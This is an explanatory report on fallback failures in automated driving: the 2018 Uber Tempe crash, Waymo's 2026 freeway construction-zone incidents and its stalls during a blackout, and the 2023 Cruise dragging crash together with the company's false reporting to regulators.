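Mercedes launched the revised S-Class in January 2026 without Drive Pilot, which the German press attributed to weak demand and high costs. Soon afterwards, BMW was also reported to be dropping its system from the revised 7 Series. Both companies have put more effort into Level 2 systems, which work on many more roads but need the driver to watch the road constantly. General Motors, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that from 2028 it would offer a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

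The costs have much to do with the fallback. After a fault, a Level 3 car must be able to drive on for ten seconds and then stop, so it needs spare hardware that a Level 2 car can largely do without. Buyers paid for that hardware and got a feature that worked mainly in slow motorway traffic. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, Level 2 drivers took over somewhat faster, with a mean of 2.1 seconds against 2.8 at Level 3 and above. But Level 2 drivers have to notice many problems without a takeover request, and no rule requires the car to keep driving on its own for ten seconds while they take over.

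## Fallbacks that never started: Uber in 2018 and Waymo on freeways in 2026

A fallback does nothing until something triggers it. The rules for Level 3 cars list events that must trigger a request for the driver to intervene, but the car still has to recognise those events. An Uber test car in 2018 and several of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2026 kept driving into danger because the trigger came too late or never came.

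On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system (ADS) meant to drive mapped routes by itself. Because the system was still in development, an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

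### Five seconds of changing labels

| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the ADS classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
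| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path, an emergency, but it held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Operator began to steer |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time and the ADS reported no fault, but it mispredicted where she would go. The software assigned a likely goal to most kinds of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had classified that person as a pedestrian and kept tracking them as one. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the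 object's earlier positions, so it treated Herzberg as a series of new objects even though she was walking across the road the whole time.

The changing labels could have been used to trigger a fallback. When they began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, the car was about 72 metres from the point where it hit her. Braking at half the ADS's limit would have stopped it in roughly 65 metres. But no matter how uncertain the ADS was about what an object was, it reacted only if it predicted that their paths would cross.

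### Action suppression

When the ADS detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake for one second. Uber had designed this delay, called *action suppression*, for situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the delay, the ADS checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

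After the one-second delay, the ADS would brake fully only if it could still prevent the collision within the same limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. A car has to brake harder to stop as it gets closer to an obstacle, so if stopping would exceed the limits at the start of the delay, it would exceed them by more at the end, unless the obstacle had moved. In a real emergency where the obstacle stayed in the way, the ADS would therefore not brake hard at all.

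In Tempe, the delay probably mattered less than the slow recognition before it. The NTSB calculated that a driver braking at 0.92 g, the hardest the car could brake, would have had to start about two seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. The delay began after that point, when it was too late for a full stop.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the ADS had braked at once, within its own limits, the car would still have hit her, but at a little over 30 mph instead of 39. The main obstacle to slowing the car further was the cap on how quickly the braking could build up. Uber later quadrupled that cap. With the higher cap, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties, which she might have survived.

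### Leaving it to the operator

Uber relied on the operator to make up for each of these weaknesses. The car gave her no alert when the suppression began, so she had to notice the emergency herself. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which left her far less time than drivers in the takeover experiments needed.

The software did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators routinely encountered such people. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train the operators to watch for them.

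The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on and its sensors working perfectly. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

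Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee also sat in the car to record unusual events. Uber then gave this job to the person behind the wheel, because a new tablet made it simpler and the company wanted to run more cars. The operator's work now required her to look away from the road occasionally, with nobody beside her to notice a hazard she missed.

Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

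It also found that Uber should have expected this failure, because people monitor automation less carefully the more reliably it works. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them. The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

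The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which she may have made because drugs had impaired her judgement.

Most of Uber's choices are defensible individually. The investigators accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in an experimental system that will make mistakes. But every choice depended on the same backup, a human operator, who in this case was looking away about a third of the time. The FAA's limit on hidden failures would not allow an aircraft's last protection to be missing nearly that often.

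### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel, so no one in the car is responsible for noticing what the system misses. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

Waymo's cars began driving into closed construction zones in spring 2026. In the Phoenix area, they passed signs announcing ramp closures and entered the zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed off a lane. The Washington Times (2026) took these details from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo attributed the events there to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

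Waymo paused its freeway rides in May to work on the software, according to SFist (2026), and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. For Waymo, a recall usually means a software update. This recall began on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the regulator's entry. It was meant to keep cars out of closed zones and to enable them to detect when they were in one. Waymo later resumed freeway rides.

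The update did not solve the problem. In early November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another, on Interstate 280, tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles during a *traffic break*, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. It also reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

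California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from recurring incursions into active work zones. It said the US 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes. To return, Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

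Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. By 17 November, it had also paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

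On 20 November, Waymo announced a second recall over closed freeway lanes, this time covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) quotes the company as saying that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a software remedy and had stopped carrying passengers on freeways.

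Waymo also says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That can be true even if they handle closed lanes badly, because driving in closed lanes makes up a tiny share of their mileage. Eleven incidents without a collision are also weak evidence of safety, much like the safe outcomes that reassured Airbus before flight 447.

### Holding back and failing to recognise

The Uber car tracked Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it recognised any danger, and then it held back from responding. Waymo's cars, as far as the company has explained, often failed to recognise that their lane was closed, so they drove on as usual. But the company allowed in June that some of its cars had detected a construction zone and given more weight to another hazard. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars recalled that the lanes were merging when the car began to behave strangely.

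Engineers can find suppressed actions fairly easily, because the software can record each one. Uber could have checked its records to see how often the hazard had been real. But if a car does not recognise a closure, its records may look like normal driving, so somebody outside the system has to notice. Passengers and other drivers filmed some of Waymo's incidents.

A trigger can also work and then lapse too early. On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. It had finished updating the software on 6 November. The car had been following the officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. As with Uber's discarded tracking history, the software seems to have given too little weight to what the sensors had detected a moment earlier.

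Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. It also mentioned features designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. If those features played a part, trying to stop the cars from blocking the road made them move off too soon. NHTSA began looking into the remedy in November 2026 because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo introduced it.

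### Missed and false triggers

Every trigger can fail by missing a real hazard or by starting a fallback when there is no hazard. With the same sensors and software, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If *p* is the probability that a hazard is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real one and *F* the harm from reacting to a false one, the car should react when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

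If ignoring a pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless hard stop, the car should brake once the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about 1 in 1,000. But *F* depends on where the car is.

In this invented example, a fleet meets 100 real emergencies and 100,000 harmless situations that look similar. Half of the missed emergencies end in a serious collision. A needless hard stop causes a serious collision in one of every 2,000 cases on a slow street and one of every 200 on a freeway, where the traffic behind is faster.

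| When the car brakes hard | Emergencies missed | Needless stops | Serious collisions, slow street | Serious collisions, freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first suspicion | 1 | 5,000 | 3.0 | 25.5 |
| After a short check | 10 | 500 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| When almost certain | 30 | 20 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

The car should brake at the first suspicion on the slow street but check first on the freeway. A company that judged its cars by the number of needless stops would choose the option in the last row, which is the worst one for the slow street. Needless stops are also much easier to count than missed hazards, because every needless stop annoys somebody, while most missed hazards don't lead to a collision.

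A stricter threshold also changes who bears the risk. Uber's delay protected the people in the car and the traffic behind it from sudden braking, but put anyone in front at more risk. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count does not show how many of the 25 followed a needless stop. A looser threshold would put more of the risk on following traffic, and on whoever has to deal with the stopped cars if many stop at once. It could also lead people to switch the system off after too many needless activations, as F-16 pilots might have done, leaving the car with no protection.

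Better recognition can reduce both kinds of error. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also phased out action suppression and let the ADS brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber reported no increase in false alarms on the road, which suggests that action suppression had partly been making up for poor tracking. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

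A car can also respond in stages. Easing off the accelerator when the system keeps reclassifying an object has almost no downside if the object turns out to be harmless, so the car can do it on weaker evidence than a hard stop requires. Uber's system did the reverse and planned to slow gently only once a collision was unavoidable.

Waymo's fallback was to take its whole fleet off the freeways. This fits the rule for aircraft that designers must forbid operation wherever they have no working monitor. It also prevents missed closures and needless stops on those roads. But some trips move to ordinary streets, where they may take longer and the cars meet more pedestrians and junctions.

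To return to freeways, Waymo will have to show that its cars detect every closure and that they don't brake hard for every stray cone. Needless hard braking is dangerous at freeway speed, and a test of detection alone wouldn't reveal it.

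## Cruise in October 2023: harm done while pulling over

Unlike Waymo's cars, which drove on when they should have started a fallback, a driverless taxi in San Francisco started one on 2 October 2023 when it should have stayed where it was. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver had just hit a pedestrian and thrown her in front of the taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled over to get out of the traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

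Most of the details come from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports but blacked out much of Exponent's. Smith writes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew harsher conclusions.

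### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The taxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the taxi in the lane nearer the kerb. After the light turned green, the pedestrian began crossing on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane, then paused in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed | What happened |
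|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | About 5.5 mph | She stepped into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | About 13.5 mph | She left the taxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | About 18 mph | The taxi's software began to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She landed in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The taxi began to brake and steer to the right |
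| 0 | 18.6 mph | The taxi hit her, and its software registered a side impact |
| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 | 0 | It set off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Moving | Wheel-speed readings triggered a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The taxi came to its final stop |

The taxi had stood still for a twentieth of a second. The Nissan's driver left the scene.

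### Whether the taxi could have missed her

Exponent calculated that, to avoid the pedestrian, the taxi would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, at the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman's conclusion that an immediate response would have prevented the collision is therefore true only if "immediate" leaves no time for detecting her. The taxi took about half a second to respond, and a quicker response would have made the impact less severe but would not have prevented it.

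Koopman's argument about the seconds before she landed is stronger. By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the taxi's predictions were consistent with the Nissan hitting her. But its planning software checked only whether either of them would cross the taxi's path, not whether they would collide with each other. When the Nissan hit her, the taxi still had 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent says the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the first, but that is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The claim is more plausible for human drivers, who need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

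The taxi had also more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken California law, which requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk or take other action to protect them, though the law's wording gives the company some room to disagree. If the taxi had waited until she was out of its lane before accelerating, it would have been much further back when she landed.

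### Three errors about position

Exponent found no fault in the taxi's hardware or software that could have contributed to the crash. The taxi pulled over because it had wrongly located the impact, the pedestrian and itself.

Cruise's software used the last tracked position of an object to work out which part of the car it had struck. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars that supplied this position, so they could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, although the front bumper had hit her.

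The software's second error concerned her location afterwards. It briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but neither classified nor tracked them, although a camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

The third error was a mislabelled lane edge in the software's map. The software was looking for a place to stop in the outermost lane, and the taxi was already in that lane, but the mislabelling made the software reject its current position. With a correct map, the taxi might have stayed where it was despite the other two errors.

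Changing object labels were a major cause of the Uber crash, but they did not affect Cruise's choice to pull over. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian. This was suitably cautious, but it did not help because the software had the wrong location for what it had hit.

### Why the taxi was designed to leave its lane

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's cars pulled over after many collisions and stayed still after others, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the impact seemed. According to Exponent, the software ranked this collision as less severe because it appeared to be a side impact, so it selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

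The published report omits the exact rules, but the distinction between front and side collisions makes some sense. A person hit by the front of a car can end up under it, while someone who touches its side is more likely to end up next to it.

Leaving the lane is also reasonable after a minor scrape with another car, because a car that stays there is exposed to traffic and may hold up an ambulance. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this could have encouraged the design.

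A small chance that somebody is under the car changes the calculation. This example uses invented numbers and the same kind of sum as the earlier one about stranded cars. A car has just stopped after a collision, and help will take 30 minutes. Each minute in the lane carries a 5 in a million chance of a serious collision on a city street and 50 in a million on a motorway. At the roadside, the chance per minute is 1 in a million in the city and 2 in a million on the motorway. The move itself adds 10 in a million in the city and 500 in a million on the motorway.

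| Response | City street, risk per million | Motorway, risk per million |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane for 30 minutes | 150 | 1,500 |
| Pull over at once, with nobody under the car | 40 | 560 |
| Wait one minute, then pull over, with nobody under the car | 44 | 608 |

If moving the car with somebody underneath always causes a serious injury, staying in the city lane is safer than pulling over at once when the chance that somebody is there exceeds 110 in a million, or about 1 in 9,100. On the motorway, the threshold is about 1 in 1,100. The chance is probably below both thresholds after a scrape with a van, but it is far above them after a collision with a pedestrian. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, lists five collisions between Cruise's cars and pedestrians. One of the cars dragged somebody, and even a rate far below one in five would justify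 staying still.

A rule to stay still after any contact would therefore have been better in this crash, but it is too broad for general use. It would leave cars standing in fast traffic after trivial damage, and it would be wrong for a car that is on fire or on a railway line. A better rule is to stay still after hitting a person or an unidentified object, wherever on the car the impact seems to have been, until someone has checked. In the city, the minute's wait in the table adds only 4 in a million to the risk, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented one dragging in every 250,000 such stops.

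### A fallback with the same blind spot

The fallback failed because it relied on the same tracking that had already lost the pedestrian. The taxi braked late, after its software had stopped tracking her reliably, and the software then used a faulty track to choose its response to the collision. A fallback needs information that stays reliable when the main system's information fails. Extra hardware alone doesn't provide this, since the car would also have blocked most of the view of her from a second set of lidars in the same places.

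The taxi stopped dragging the pedestrian because of its only source of information that did not depend on tracking, the rotation of its wheels. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, which made the left rear wheel turn out of step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that it took three seconds and matches one of Cruise's gradual stops. According to Quinn Emanuel, the taxi could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

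This protection was accidental. Cruise's five degraded states ranged from finishing the day's work to stopping quickly in the lane. They were based on how well the car could still drive, and a car can still drive normally with a person trapped underneath.

Cruise could have used such signals deliberately. The anti-lock brakes activated as the wheel ran over her, 1.6 seconds before the taxi set off again. The software also had a record of a pedestrian who had been a few feet away and then vanished. Either signal could have kept the taxi still until a person had looked at the scene. Both would cause some false alarms, for example when a car brakes on a slippery road or a pedestrian walks behind a van. But if the software checked for them only after a collision, a false alarm would usually cause only a short wait.

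### Koopman's lessons

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a crash until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone underneath. This would have prevented the dragging. The standard is hard to meet because bystanders gather after a crash and most sensors cannot detect people under the car. Unless designers add sensors there, in practice a person has to approve the movement.

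That fits another of Koopman's recommendations, to wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the taxi was still pulling over. If the taxi had waited ten seconds, they could have seen something of the crash before it moved. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one of them described audible bumps and the pedestrian on the car's bonnet. Quinn Emanuel could not interview that person to check the account.

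Other evidence suggests that waiting might not have been enough. Cruise's director of systems integrity planned to tell regulators that remote staff had rated the collision as minor, and the car was designed to pull over after minor collisions. The first video the remote staff received was only three seconds long. Remote staff need the right pictures to make a good decision, and the car should stay put if they are unsure or the connection fails.

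Koopman also believes that Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. The taxi started moving 1.83 seconds after the impact, and drivers in the takeover experiments usually needed two or three seconds to act, so a safety driver might not have stopped it from moving but would probably have shortened the dragging. Uber's operator missed a hazard because she was looking away, but even a distracted safety driver would have felt the car run over somebody.

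Another recommendation is that remote staff call the emergency services whenever they think someone may be hurt. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did so. A bystander's call reached dispatchers about two minutes after the crash. Mercedes had already built an automatic emergency call into Drive Pilot's stop, which makes the omission harder to excuse.

### What Cruise told the regulators

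By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. The company's leaders were focused on news reports that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. Staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting her, even after senior members of the communications team had learned otherwise.

In meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day, Cruise tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned what the officials might have missed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later, but its first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. Some employees thought the reports only had to describe the collision, although NHTSA's instructions also asked for details of what happened afterwards.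 They were treating the fallback as separate from the accident, when it had probably made the injuries much worse.

The California DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Its order mainly cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce.

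Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and said the evidence did not establish that employees had meant to mislead regulators. A later criminal case weakens that conclusion. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and would avoid prosecution if it complied with a three-year agreement. It had already agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty (Fortune, 2024). Under its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details about the driving system to four of them.

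### What the recall changed

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars to update the part that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise said a car with the new software would have stayed still in the October crash. It did not explain whether the update located impacts more accurately or made cars less likely to move after a collision, so outsiders could not judge how it would handle a different crash.

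The chief executive had called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer had decided against grounding the fleet after engineers raised the question. Cruise later estimated that the same flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision by then was about 5 percent at the lower rate and 39 percent at the higher rate. One crash doesn't establish the true rate, but it makes the higher one more likely.

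Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and planned to add it to the driverless ones before they returned to service. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating as a business and none of its automated cars were on public roads.

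## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: a whole fleet stopping at once

Cruise's taxi might not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited for its remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went out. Many of Waymo's taxis there waited for the company's remote staff, some of them in the middle of junctions.

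Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests a check first from *remote assistance*, staff who guide driverless cars from a distance, usually without steering them. One request is easy to handle, but that evening so many cars sent one at about the same time that the staff fell behind.

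### From the fire to the suspension

Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The city replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which draws on emergency call records. The table combines both filings with the electricity company's timing from Smart Cities Dive (2025) and the mayor's text messages from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

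| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins, and it peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way for other crews |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
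| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo at first refused to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.

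Many cars stopped more than once, so some news reports were wrong to describe the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo also points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. More importantly, the total doesn't account for how long the stops lasted, so a car that drives on after two minutes counts the same as one that blocks a street for 40.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. The city's records are weak evidence against this. One car was in firefighters' way at 2:20, and emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline at around 3:00.

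### What the stopped cars did to the city

The SFMTA, which runs San Francisco's streets and public transport, counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. The agency believes the real numbers were much higher, because its staff were too busy to write reports. It also says it can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout.

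Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two more.

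The hotline was supposed to help when a car blocked an ambulance, but the blackout that stopped the cars also overloaded the hotline. Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had delayed its answers to callers too, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. A similar failure had occurred on a smaller scale in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during an emergency without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo. From July 2026, a state law requires companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

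### How a short check becomes a long wait

The work that a fleet creates for its remote staff depends on three numbers:

staff needed = *N* × *r* × *s* ÷ 60

where *N* is the number of cars, *r* the number of requests each car makes per hour of driving, and *s* the minutes that staff spend on each request. If the result is higher than the number of staff on duty, a queue forms.

In this example with invented numbers, ten staff serve 800 cars and spend half a minute on each request. On a normal day, each car makes one request an hour, which keeps about seven of the ten staff busy. A car rarely waits longer than the answer takes. If the cars' requests are independent, only about one five-minute period in 20,000 will bring more requests than the staff can answer in that time, so ten staff look like plenty.

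A blackout then raises the rate to three requests per car an hour. The fleet now needs 20 staff but has ten. At first, 40 requests arrive each minute and the staff answer 20, so the number of stopped cars grows by 20 a minute. About 160 cars are stopped after ten minutes and about 310 after half an hour. The growth slows because stopped cars make no new requests. The number of stopped cars levels off at 400, because the other 400 make 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer.

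| Requests per car per hour of driving | Staff needed | Cars stopped once the queue settles | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | Half a minute |
| 2 | 13 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 40 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Doubling the requests from one an hour to two makes each stop 20 times as long, because the load exceeds what the staff can handle. A test with one car, or with a hundred, would not reveal the problem. The company would see half-minute delays until most of its cars needed help at once.

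Even after the lights came back on and each car returned to one request an hour, the ten staff would need about another 40 minutes to clear the 400 waiting cars. Suspending the service would not clear the queue immediately either, because the cars would still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking space. If each of the 800 cars needed two more answers to get there, the staff would need 80 minutes to give them. This may partly explain why the city received most of its reports after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

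### What is known about Waymo's staffing

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They only respond to requests and don't watch the cars. About half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the employee then returns to a shared pool to help another car.

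The letter does not say how often cars make requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose this. Without this rate, *r*, nobody outside a company can calculate how close its staff are to being overloaded.

The published figures also don't easily explain the backlog. If cars had requested a check at every one of the 7,000 dark signals, and each check had taken half a minute, the total would have been 58 hours of work, which 70 people could finish in 50 minutes. The crossings were spread over several hours, so there should have been little or no queue. Fewer than 70 people may have been available, since the staff also had to serve other cities and Waymo lets them handle only the kinds of request they have qualified for. Each check may have taken minutes, or cars may have made repeated requests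 as the traffic around them became gridlocked. Waymo hasn't said which of these happened.

It is also unclear why cars that got no answer stayed where they were. Waymo told the senator that its cars usually resolve a question themselves before remote staff answer. That probably works when the scene changes, for example when a delivery van drives off, but a traffic signal without power stays dark. Waymo also says that a car that loses its connection to remote staff looks for a safe place to pull over. During the blackout, cars that were still connected but got no answer waited. Waymo seems not to have planned for a working connection with no staff free to respond.

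Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, describes a broader rule. If its staff don't respond to a truck's request, whatever the reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Such a rule would have left fewer cars standing in junctions, but hundreds of cars looking for kerb space in a jammed city would have caused another problem.

### Who should have prevented it

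Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that several experts initially suspected the blackout had cut the mobile network, and with it the cars' link to remote staff. This is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Waymo's later account indicates that the cars' requests reached the staff in large numbers.

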